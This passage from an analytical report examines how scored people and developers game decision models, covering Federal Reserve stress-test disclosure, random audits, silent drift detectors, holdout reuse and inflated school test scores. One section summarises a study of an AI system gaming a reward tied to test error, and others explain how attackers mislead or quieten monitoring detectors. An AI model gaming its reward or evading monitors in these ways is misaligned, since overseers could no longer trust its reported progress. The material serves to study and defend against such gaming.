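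In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would make its stress tests more transparent, and bank trade groups sued it the same month. On 24 October 2025 it proposed to publish full documentation of the models and to take public comments on major changes to them and on each year's scenarios. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, complained of unreasonable year-to-year swings in requirements and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (Volkova, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*). She also argued that banks could plan their capital better and that outside comments would make the models more reliable (Hintze, 2026, *Fed’s Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as ‘Step in the Right Direction’*).

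Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor in the post, cast the only vote against. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that banks would buy riskier assets wherever the published models underestimated the risk. They could also make their balance sheets look better for the test, or take out hedges they could not keep in a real crisis. If many banks favoured the same leniently treated assets, the whole system would become more fragile. He also feared a "model monoculture", in which banks stop developing their own views of risk and follow the Federal Reserve's.

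Barr expected public comments to push capital requirements down, because banks would object to whatever raised them and keep quiet about models that underestimated losses. The first round of comments partly supports this. Hintze reports that six trade groups called the proposed 2026 recession scenario too severe and implausible in places, but the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted final scenarios substantially similar to the proposed ones.

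Another of Barr's objections is hard to answer. The Federal Reserve could always publish a secret model later, but it could not make a published model secret again without changing it substantially. He thought it should have asked for comments on whether to disclose the models before disclosing them. He also pointed out that the Federal Reserve acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate how much capital would be lost as a result.

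In 2018 Randal Quarles, then vice chair for supervision and a supporter of disclosure, accepted that some banks would make trades solely to reduce their losses in the test. According to Hintze, Quarles said examiners could guard against this by watching for changes in banks' portfolios. This could work for a few dozen large banks that examiners know well, but it would be far harder for a card issuer to monitor millions of customers this way.

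The Federal Reserve kept the existing buffers until 2027 so it could first correct its models in response to comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this left banks with outdated requirements and was an early case of the stagnation he had predicted. The June 2026 test therefore did not change requirements. The Federal Reserve (2026) confirmed this when it announced that all 32 banks had passed.

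The Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* describes two rules, which largely follow the 2025 proposals. The Federal Reserve will ask for comments every year on scenarios and major model changes, and from 2028 it will average each bank's last two results. It expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with little change in the total. Barr again dissented, saying the test could no longer effectively assess whether the largest banks had enough capital.

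*Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that before the vote, Bowman highlighted two new provisions that came from public comment. It is still unknown whether banks will game the published models, because the first buffers based on models revised after public comment are not due until 2027.

Barr had instead proposed to stop using the stress tests to set binding capital requirements and to raise those requirements to compensate, according to Finadium's *Fed’s Barr proposes decoupling stress tests from regulatory capital requirements*. The tests would then be closer to a silent detector, because a bank could no longer lower its capital requirement by doing well in them. They would not be fully silent if supervisors acted on the results. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called the idea poor policy and inconsistent with the law,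 according to Banking Dive. After the final vote, the former Federal Reserve official Christopher Appel made a similar suggestion, which 鲍 reported in Chinese in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. He wanted supervisors to stop setting capital with the test and use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

### Leitner and Williams on secret tests

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams ask when a regulator should reveal its model. If the regulator reveals it, banks choose investments that pass the test even when those investments are bad for society. If the regulator keeps it secret, banks may avoid good investments for fear of failing.

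An example with invented numbers shows the second problem. A bank is considering a useful but unusual kind of loan. It will gain 2 if the loan passes the regulator's test and lose 6 if the loan fails. The bank thinks the chance of passing is 70 per cent, so its expected gain is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6, or −0.4, and it doesn't lend. If the regulator made the test easier and raised the chance to 80 per cent, the expected gain would be 0.4 and the bank would lend. But an easier test also lets through more bad loans.

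Leitner and Williams find that a regulator can always fix the underinvestment by making a secret test easier, but that revealing some of the model can be better, for example when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls do little damage. So their result favours neither full secrecy nor full disclosure. It also depends on the bank having something to lose by failing the test. A test with no consequences would not discourage good lending, so the underinvestment they attribute to secrecy would largely disappear if the model were silent.

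### Random audits and random approvals

A random audit finds the true outcome for cases picked by chance, whatever their score. People can't lower their chance of being picked by making their cases look better to a model. The results also show how common gaming is, including among cases that look ordinary.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, audits a random sample of tax returns in its National Research Program. The first study covered about 46,000 individual returns for the 2001 tax year, and the IRS later switched to smaller, annual samples. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formula that scores returns for ordinary audits. The IRS keeps that formula secret, so random audits don't require a published model, and an organisation can also publish its model without running random audits.

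Random audits can find only what auditors can recognise. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) compared random audits with other enforcement data and found that the audits missed most evasion through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed on the owners' returns. They estimated that the richest 1 per cent left more than 20 per cent of their true income unreported, including 6 percentage points from sophisticated evasion that random audits had not detected.

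Audits can also discourage gaming. Suppose an applicant gains *G* if she gets away with a lie and loses *P* if an auditor catches her, which happens with probability *a*. Lying pays when

(1 − a) × G > a × P

If the lender audits 10 per cent of applications, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain from lying to deter an applicant. A tax agency can impose fines and threaten prosecution, but a lender that only refuses the loan imposes almost no penalty. Its audits will therefore be much more useful for measuring lying than for deterring it.

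Auditing accepted cases doesn't show what would have happened to the refused ones, which is known as the selective labels problem. To find out, an organisation has to approve some of the cases it would otherwise refuse, chosen at random. Michael Manapat described how the payment company Stripe did this in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. If a firm allows 5 per cent of the payments it would normally block, each one it allows stands for 20. Suppose it would normally block 10,000 payments but allows 500 of them, and 300 of those turn out to be fraudulent. It can estimate that 6,000 of the 10,000 were fraudulent and the other 4,000 came from honest customers.

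Random approvals cost more than random audits because the firm bears the losses. If a lender approves 50 risky applicants a month and 15 per cent of them default at a cost of 5,000 each, it loses 37,500 a month, less the interest the others pay. It can reduce the cost by approving more people just below the cut-off and fewer far below it, provided it weights each outcome correctly afterwards.

### How many audits a lender needs

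Suppose 2 per cent of a lender's accepted applications contain a seriously false income, and the lender wants to know if this rises to 3 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. If it knows the old rate *p* well from past audits, and *q* is the new rate, the number of audits is

n = [1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

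which comes to about 1,745. At the old rate, the lender would expect about 35 false incomes among them, and it would take 47 or more as evidence of a rise. At the new rate, it would expect about 52. If it had no past audits, it would need about 3,800 in each of two periods.

The table assumes an audit costs 60, including a call to the employer and a check of payslips. The lender, the same one as in the earlier break-even example, makes 4,000 loans a month and audits 400 of them.

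| Rise in bad cases | Audits needed | Cost | Months at 400 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 480 | 29,000 | 1.2 |
| 2% to 3% | 1,745 | 105,000 | 4.4 |
| 2% to 2.5% | 6,580 | 395,000 | 16 |
| 0.2% to 0.3% | 17,800 | 1,070,000 | 45 |

The audits cost 24,000 a month, more than the 20,000 that the same lender lost by reserving features for a detector. But they can stop bad loans if the lender checks incomes before paying out. At the old rate, it finds eight false incomes a month. If half of those borrowers would have defaulted at a cost of 5,000 each, the audits save 20,000, which covers most of their cost. If 3 per cent of incomes are false, each audit saves an average of 75 and costs 60, so the lender should check everyone.

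For this lender, audits look better than a detector because they cost about the same, measure the problem directly and leave every feature in the decision model. They are much less attractive when bad cases are rare, as in card fraud, or when a check takes an expert several days.

### Keeping the audit schedule private

Random audits still need some secrecy. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports a figure to its regulator in 12 rounds, modelled on six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. A cheating firm adds 5 percentage points to its figure. The regulator checks the true figure in some rounds and objects if the report is off by more than sampling error could explain. For a figure near 50 per cent, the regulator allows an error of 3.1 points with a sample of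 1,000 and 9.8 points with a sample of 100.

| What the firm does | How the regulator audits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats in every round | Every third round, published | Caught at the first audit |
| Cheats only in unaudited rounds | Any published schedule | Never caught |
| Cheats in every round | Four random rounds, kept private | Caught in all 30 runs |
| Guesses the schedule and cheats in the other rounds | Four random rounds, kept private | Caught in all 30 runs |
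| Cheats and cuts its sample from 1,000 to 100 | Any of three fixed schedules | Never caught |
| Cheats and cuts its sample from 1,000 to 100 | Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | Caught at the first audit |

Choosing the rounds at random did not help if the firm could see the choice in advance. Auditing more often after a suspicious report did not help either, because the firm reported honestly in the published audit rounds and never triggered the extra audits. The minimum sample worked, but it would also catch an honest firm with few customers.

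The private schedule did well partly because the simulated firm cheated so often. When it guessed the schedule, it cheated in eight of 12 rounds, so it could escape only by guessing all four audits correctly, a chance of 1 in 495. A firm that cheated in one round would escape two times in three. Burnat and Davidson also gave the regulator perfect knowledge of the true figure, and the simulated firm did not learn or respond to penalties. They present the results as a stress test of audit designs and make no claim about how real firms behave.

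Even so, the benchmark shows that a regulator can publish the rule, the share of cases it audits and the penalties, and keep only the draw of cases secret. The draw is a much better secret than the split of features in Predict-Detect, because the regulator can make a new one at no cost and knowing one draw doesn't help anyone predict the next.

### Duties to explain decisions

American lenders can't keep their decision models entirely secret. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The regulation's official commentary requires these reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

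A silent detector's features play no part in the refusal, so the lender doesn't have to list them as reasons, and listing them would be inaccurate. But a disagreement between the detector and the decision model may lead an employee to review the application. If the employee refuses the loan after reading the payment records, those records are among the reasons and the lender has to list them.

European law gives people rights over automated decisions that significantly affect them. The SCHUFA case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to agree to a contract.

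In February 2025 the same court ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

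Neither ruling dealt with a model that changes no decision. A silent detector probably falls outside both, since no lender uses its score to decide on an applicant. But Europeans also have a general right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them, even if the data plays no part in a decision. A borrower could therefore ask for her detector score, and the lender would need a legal ground to refuse. The lender could reduce the risk of having to disclose scores by keeping daily counts of disagreements and deleting the individual scores.

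A detector that falls outside these duties may have little accountability. Applicants don't know it exists, and under SR 26-2 a bank might subject it to little internal review. The procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests letting an independent examiner inspect the detector without publishing it. The examiner could check whether it works and whether its features unfairly single out a group of people.

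### What audits can't do cheaply or quickly

Checking facts would have done little about the subprime loans that Rajan and colleagues studied, because the same accurate facts had come to indicate a higher risk than before. An auditor would have had to wait for borrowers to default to see this, but a detector can show, without data on outcomes, that the relationships between features have changed.

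Random audits are also slow to find gaming concentrated in one place. For the lender with 4,000 loans, a rise from 2 to 3 per cent means 40 extra false incomes a month, and all of them might come from one broker. If the lender audits a tenth of its loans, it finds about four of the 40. A detector scores all 40, although it may classify only some of them differently from the decision model.

The two methods differ most in how they scale. Suppose a detector normally disagrees with the decision model on 5 per cent of cases, but on about half of the gamed ones. A rise in gaming from 2 to 3 per cent then raises the disagreement rate to about 5.5 per cent. By the same formula as for audits, an organisation needs about 15,300 cases to detect this. The lender would need almost four months, only slightly less than the 4.4 months its audits take. A card issuer with 100,000 payments a day would need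 less than four hours. The issuer would need 1,745 investigations to detect the same rise by auditing, or about 580 hours of work at 20 minutes each.

The detector has this advantage only if normal disagreement is very steady. If it varies as much as in the earlier Predict-Detect example, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a half-point rise will almost never trigger an alarm, however many payments the issuer handles.

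## How an unused detector can still be gamed, and how to protect it

The comparisons so far assume that nobody games the detector itself. That assumption can fail, even though keeping the detector out of decisions is meant to remove both the reason to game it and the chance to learn how. Applicants have little reason to game it, because satisfying the detector won't get them a loan. But the organisation's own developers may want to prevent alarms, since an alarm suggests that their model is failing. Both groups can also learn about the detector from what the organisation does after an alarm.

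Outsiders and developers are separate threats to the detector. Applicants, brokers and fraudsters adapt the cases they submit, while developers adapt the decision model, or the detector's input data, until the detector stops raising alarms. Even if a bank hides its detector's features completely from borrowers, its own modelling team can still make the detector useless this way.

### Leaks to the people being scored

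A leak path is any route by which the detector's behaviour influences the decision model, its developers or the people scored. Investigations are probably the most common one, because few organisations would pay for a detector and then ignore the cases it flags. Suppose a card issuer cancels 2 per cent of accepted orders after later checks, but 30 per cent of those its detector flags, which include orders to unfamiliar addresses. A fraudster sends ten orders to unfamiliar addresses and ten otherwise identical orders to familiar ones. The issuer will cancel about three of the first ten and probably none of the others, so the fraudster learns that the address matters.

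Retraining after an alarm gives attackers information too. When a trick stops working, they know that somebody noticed it and can look for what gave it away. Retraining can also make the two models more alike, because the decision model learns from the attacks that the detector caught. Splitting the features again or promoting the detector exposes the detector's features to probing, as described earlier.

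A silent detector can be gamed even if nothing about it leaks. A borrower who wants to look wealthier might borrow 5,000 from his brother for a month. That raises both the savings he states on the form and the balance in his bank records, so he fools the detector without knowing it exists. Gaming aimed at other lenders can fool it too. If a rival starts scoring applicants on their bank records, brokers will teach clients to tidy up their accounts, and some of those clients will also apply to the lender with the silent detector. That lender can't prevent this by keeping bank records out of its own decisions, because it doesn't control how others use them.

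Information about the detector can also leak. An employee may leave to work for a broker, or the company that supplies the payment records may name the lender in its advertising. Even without a leak, an attacker can probe the decision model to learn which features it ignores and, if they suspect there is a detector, guess that it uses some of those.

Sethi and Kantardzic warn that attackers may mislead a drift detector as well as evade it. For example, a fraudster could cause false alarms by submitting hundreds of harmless payments with odd values in every feature the decision model ignores. Some of these payments would make the two models disagree, and the issuer would investigate and find nothing wrong. After a few such alarms, the issuer might widen the range of disagreement it treats as normal, and the real attack could then go unnoticed.

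### How developers can quiet an alarm

Developers don't have to be dishonest to defeat a detector. Suppose a lender makes 4,000 loans a month and 400 of them come from one broker who inflates incomes. The models disagree on 45 per cent of that broker's loans and 5 per cent of the rest, which comes to 9 per cent overall. If a manager judges the modelling team by how many alarms it has, the team has several ways to improve its record:

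- It can investigate the broker.
- It can remove the broker's loans from monitoring because of "data quality problems", which returns the rate to 5 per cent.
- It can recalculate the normal range from the last six months, when the inflated incomes had already begun.
- It can train the decision model to match the detector's answers.

Only the investigation does anything about the incomes, but the other three could all pass for routine maintenance.

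A developer can also game the detector without meaning to. A developer who builds a new decision model every month may check each draft against the detector and discard those it flags. After enough drafts, the remaining model may be one that happens to look good on the cases used for checking. Machine learning researchers have studied this problem, and their results show how many checks a detector can be used for before it becomes unreliable.

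### What each look at the detector costs

Developers usually set aside some labelled cases, called a holdout set, to test a model on data it did not learn from. The first test is fair, but if they change the model in response and test it again on the same cases, they start to fit it to the quirks of those cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, worked out how to reuse a holdout set without this happening.

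A bank could store a panel of 10,000 cases and use it to measure how often each draft disagrees with the detector. For a model that developers chose without any results from the panel, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the panel's disagreement rate is more than ε away from the true rate. With *n* cases, that chance is at most

2 × exp(−2nε²)

Now suppose the developers ask *k* yes-or-no questions, such as whether a draft would set off the alarm, and choose each new draft in the light of the answers. There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one final model. Dwork and colleagues add up the chances of error over all the sequences, which multiplies the limit by 2ᵏ. Setting the result equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the worst-case error:

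ε = √((k × ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With 10,000 cases and δ at 0.05, the error stays within these limits at least 95 per cent of the time:

| Yes-or-no answers given | Worst-case error in the disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 6.0 points |

In the earlier Predict-Detect example, normal disagreement was 5 per cent and the alarm went off at 11 per cent. After 100 answers, a model that actually disagrees with the detector on 11 per cent of cases could show a normal 5 per cent on the panel. Using four times as many cases would halve every figure in the table.

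Reporting exact figures uses up a panel much faster than reporting alarms. The number of disagreements among 10,000 cases can take 10,001 values, so one exact report reveals as much as about 13 yes-or-no answers, and eight are as damaging as about 106. Alarms that rarely go off use up the panel more slowly. If developers look 100 times and the alarm goes off at most three times, there are only 166,751 possible sequences of answers, and the worst-case error is 2.8 points, compared with 6.0 if the number of alarms isn't limited. Dwork and colleagues use the same reasoning in a method they call SparseValidate.

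Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a result on the developers' training data with the corresponding result on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus random noise, the developers get their training figure back. Otherwise they get the holdout figure with noise added, and this uses up one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering. Developers can therefore ask a huge number of questions as long as few of the answers reveal overfitting.

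None of this covers applicants who adapt. The formula assumes that the stored cases are a random sample of those the model will meet, but gaming makes new cases unlike the stored ones. The formula also misses one of the ways developers can quiet an alarm: if the decision model learns to copy the detector, the two disagree less on new cases as well as stored ones. The panel would then report the disagreement rate accurately, but the rate would no longer show gaming.

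### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem on a larger scale, because hundreds of people try to improve their scores on the same hidden answers. Kaggle, which runs such competitions, calculates public scores from one part of the test data and keeps another part for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a participant could raise his public score without learning anything about the problem. He submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score at least half, and takes their majority answer for each case. Each of these submissions is right slightly more often than chance on the scored cases, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions scored on 4,000 cases would give him a public score of about 57 per cent, although he would still be right only half the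 time on new cases.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions under Kaggle's method, while the Ladder's limit on error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the possible error by ten under Kaggle's method, but multiplies the Ladder's limit by only about 1.26.

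The Ladder works less well if one person can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed to keep the error low grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A bank with five modelling teams that share results should count all their looks together. If it gives each team its own allowance, it needs about five times as many stored cases for the same protection.

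These limits describe what a determined person could do, and ordinary developers probably do much less damage. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The rankings hardly changed because little overfitting had occurred. They suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats the last one are effectively following the Ladder already. For most lenders, a team that quietly stops monitoring a broker is probably a greater danger than one that overfits to a panel.

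### Rewards based on a sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, find that rewarding someone for a test result can be safe under strict conditions, even though it seems riskier than allowing repeated looks at the result. They study an AI system that earns a reward whenever its prediction error on a fixed test falls and loses the same amount if the error rises. The system can't inspect or change the test.

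Suppose a system's error goes from 1.0 to 0.8, up to 0.9 and then down to 0.7. The rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.3, the overall improvement. If only the falls counted, the total would be 0.4, and a system could keep collecting rewards forever by repeatedly getting worse and then better. In one experiment, counting only the falls produced a total reward of 1.417 even though the system's error had risen slightly.

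A finite test can score the system wrongly at both the start and the end, so total reward can exceed true improvement by up to twice the test's largest error on any model the system could become. This limit is useful only if the system can't memorise the test. Mittal and Gupta simulated an attacker that saw only its scores and queried a 200-item test 8,000 times. The table shows how far its apparent improvement exceeded its real improvement; the limit in this simulation was 1.64.

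| How the test released scores | Excess improvement | Runs in which the attack passed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores on the same items | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Scores on a fresh sample of items each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| The Ladder | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded scores | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| A single score | 0 | 0 of 20 |

A larger test also helped. When the researchers released exact scores, the attack passed the limit in every run with up to 800 items and in none with 3,200 or more.

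The experiment supports rounding, limiting looks and counting rises as well as falls, but it doesn't show that it's safe to reward a modelling team for a quiet alarm. Mittal and Gupta's system has to predict the right answers, so its error falls only if it gets better at the task. But a modelling team can lower disagreement by copying the detector, which may not improve the lender's decisions. Mittal and Gupta also caution that their guarantee doesn't show that a test captures everything its owner cares about.

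### Evidence from school tests

American schools provide decades of evidence on how a high-stakes measure compares with a low-stakes one. State tests can affect careers. In Kentucky, according to Education Week (1998), good results could earn teachers a statewide total of millions of dollars in bonuses, while poor results could bring sanctions such as outside intervention. In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate. The federal government gives the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) to samples of pupils. It produced no scores for individual pupils or schools, so nobody could earn a bonus from it.

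NAEP follows a published framework that a national panel agreed on, so comparing it with state tests is better evidence about removing incentives than about hiding features. If stakes distort scores, state test results should rise faster than NAEP results for pupils of the same age in the same state.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found such a gap. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations on the national NAEP test, depending on the group of pupils, and by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test. For comparison, small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25. Texas published its questions after each test and used very similar ones the next year, so pupils could practise the format. Klein and colleagues think coaching is a plausible explanation but did not establish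 the cause.

They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state test tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.53. But when the researchers compared school averages, those correlations fell to between −0.07 and 0.21, although school averages on the other three tests agreed closely with each other. One possible reason is that some schools coached their pupils much more than others. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in one part of the state. Still, a lender could follow their example and compare its two models broker by broker as well as loan by loan.

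RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) examined how much of Kentucky's large score gains reflected real learning. Klein and colleagues cite it among the studies that found inflated scores.

More recent gaps are smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that state results rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP results in each two-year period between 2009 and 2024. It cites Jacob (2007), who found a gap of 0.08 in four states in the 1990s, and Ho (2007), who found the same average gap in 26 states.

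One of the two main objections to reading these gaps as inflation is that pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues reply that low effort should lower NAEP scores by a similar amount every year, which leaves the gains unaffected. This reply fails if effort declines over time.

The other objection is that the tests cover different material, so a state that concentrates on its own curriculum may see real gains that NAEP misses. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, accept this and conclude that the simple comparison is useful only when the gap is very large. Two tests without stakes can also disagree. Education Next's *Revelations from the TIMSS* reports average yearly gains of 1.6 per cent of a standard deviation on NAEP and 0.8 per cent on TIMSS, an international test.

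| Comparison | Extra gain per two years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Texas state test over NAEP, fourth-grade reading, 1994–98 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| State tests over NAEP, four states, 1990s | 0.08 |
| State tests over NAEP, 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.08 |
| State tests over NAEP, 2009–24 | 0.05 |
| NAEP over TIMSS | 0.016 |

The last row covers different subjects and years from the others, so it is only a rough guide to how much two ungamed tests might diverge. The gaps involving state tests are at least three times as large, so high stakes probably inflated the Texas scores, though differences in content could explain more of the recent gap.

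A test without stakes can still be imprecise. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state, subject and grade, and reardon and colleagues estimate that more than half of the variation in its two-year trends is noise. In some cases, a statistical estimate based on state test results alone predicts the true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP trend. A lender could face the same choice between a precise score that people game and a noisy one that they don't.

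The group of people taking a test can also change. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading score on NAEP rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998. An analysis by Lauress Wise shows that the share of pupils left out of the results rose from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent over the same period. If the additional 5 per cent would have scored 40 points below everyone else, leaving them out would have added about 2 points to the average. Researchers looked at how similar pupils had done on the state's own test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported (Hoff, 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*). They could check this only because someone had data on the missing pupils. A lender that lets its modelling team decide which loans to monitor may have no data on the loans left out.

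Koretz and Béguin (2010) proposed adding audit questions, which are harder to coach for, to the state test itself. If the share of right answers rises from 60 to 72 per cent on the usual questions but only from 60 to 64 per cent on the audit questions, only a third of the gain carries over to questions that pupils had not practised. The same pupils answer both kinds in the same sitting, so a difference in effort can't easily explain the result. Test writers can also match the content of the two kinds. Texas's tests already included trial questions that did not count towards anyone's score. But teachers will start to coach for audit questions too once they recognise them, so the state has to keep writing new ones.

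### Protections and what they cost

An organisation can close most of the leak paths, but each protection costs something.

| Protection | Leak path it closes | Who it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owner and restricted access | Developers tune the decision model to the detector; staff and suppliers talk | Both | More staff, and slower diagnosis without the people who know the decision model best |
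| Yes-or-no alarms | Exact rates show which changes reduce disagreement | Developers | Nobody outside the owner's team sees a slow rise until it crosses the limit |
| A limit on looks, counted across teams | Developers test many drafts on the same cases | Developers | Fewer checks before a launch |
| No targets for the number of alarms | Managers reward a quiet detector | Developers | Managers lose a simple measure of performance |
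| Different data sources | One trick improves both scores | Applicants | Fees for data that the decision model can't use |
| A spare detector | Somebody has learned the main detector's features unnoticed | Both | A further set of features withheld from decisions |
| Retirement after a confirmed attack | Investigations, retraining or promotion reveal the features | Applicants | Building a replacement and finding its normal range |

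The separate owner has to control the data as well as the model. If the modelling team chooses which loans reach the detector, it can still leave out the awkward broker's loans. School testing shows the difference ownership makes. Texas teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, while trained outsiders gave NAEP. A small lender with no one to spare for this could pay an outside examiner instead.

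Yes-or-no alarms suit the modelling team, but investigators need to know which cases caused the disagreement. They can reveal less by also checking some random cases. The card issuer would then catch some of the fraudster's orders to familiar addresses too, and he would find it harder to tell what gave him away. Investigators could also wait before acting, so that he can't connect a refusal with a particular order. A delay of a few weeks may be acceptable for a loan, but a parcel bought with a stolen card would arrive before investigators acted.

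A spare detector is useful only if it fails for different reasons from the main one. If each has a 50% chance of missing an episode of gaming and their failures are independent, there is a 25% chance that both will miss it. If they rely on the same payment records, that chance could be almost 50%. The judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training had this weakness. The spare detector therefore needs its own data source. Its owner should also consult it as rarely as possible.

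Retiring a detector recovers some of the cost of keeping it secret, because once attackers know which features it uses, the lender has little reason to keep them out of its decisions. For the lender in the earlier break-even example, adding them to the decision model would save 20,000 a month. The spare then becomes the main detector, and the lender has to find data for a new spare. Independent data sources are scarce, and a lender with three of them and one confirmed attack every two years would use them all up in about six years. The lender doesn't need to retire a detector after a false alarm, provided nobody outside the detector owner's team learned what caused the alarm.

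The lender also needs random audits to check whether applicants have already learned to satisfy both models, because the models would then disagree no more than normal and the alarm would not go off. A lender that audits 400 loans a month, 2 per cent of them with false incomes, finds about 96 false incomes a year. If the detector used to disagree with the decision model on half of such loans, it should disagree on about 48 of the 96. If it disagrees on only 30, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the lender should bring in the spare.

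## What an alarm shows and how to respond

An alarm doesn't show why the disagreement rate has left its normal range. An organisation that treats every alarm as an attack will accuse honest customers and retrain models that were working. To judge whether gaming caused a rise, it has to know where the extra disagreements are, how much the rate normally varies and how common gaming is.

### Other causes of disagreement

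Suppose a lender's decision model relies on the application form and its detector relies on payment records. The lender advertises at universities, and thousands of graduates in their first jobs apply. They state their salaries honestly but have only a few months of payment records, so the detector would reject many applicants whom the decision model accepts, and disagreement between the two models rises.

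Each common cause tends to leave its own pattern.

| Cause | Groups affected | Features affected | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | A few brokers or channels, often cases just above the cut-off | Those that applicants can change | Begins once people have learned what the decision model rewards |
| New customers | The new group only | Many at once, including some that nobody gains by faking | Follows a campaign, a new branch or a new product |
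| Season | Most groups | Spending, overtime, purpose of the loan | Returns at the same time each year |
| Economic shock | Particular regions or industries, whichever broker they use | Payment records first, stated incomes later | Starts quickly and lasts for months |
| Broken data feed | Everyone whose records come from one supplier | One source, with blanks, zeros or repeated values | Starts at a particular hour |
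| Change to one model | Cases near that model's cut-off | None | Starts on the release date |

The lender should also count the two kinds of disagreement separately. Gaming mostly adds cases that the decision model accepts and the detector rejects. If the extra cases are ones that the decision model rejects and the detector accepts, a broken data feed or a change to one of the models is more likely.

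These patterns overlap. When a factory closes in a town where one broker arranges most of the loans, the disagreements look like the work of a dishonest broker. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that adversarial drift depends on the deployed model, so the lender can also test for gaming by changing the decision model. If the extra disagreements soon move to different features, somebody is probably responding to the model, since a factory closure wouldn't react to the change.

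The features behind the detector's scores can also help identify the cause of an alarm. Feature attributions estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses them to look for the cause of a model's decline. If most of the newly rejected applicants lose points because their salary payments are smaller than their stated incomes, the lender knows to check incomes first.

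### How large a rise has to be

Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a week, and its models normally disagree on 8 per cent of them. A group of brokers then starts falsifying incomes on 2 per cent of applications. The models disagree on 60 per cent of those 200 applications, or 120, and on 8 per cent of the other 9,800, or 784. That makes 904 disagreements, so the disagreement rate rises to 9.04 per cent.

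If the rate varied only because a different random set of people applied each week, its standard error would be

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000) = 0.27 percentage points

The rise of 1.04 points would then be 3.8 standard errors, and a rise that large would occur in a normal week about once every 300 years. But seasons, advertising and pay days also move the rate. If its week-to-week standard deviation is 0.6 points, the same rise is only 1.7 standard deviations, and a larger one would occur in about two normal weeks a year.

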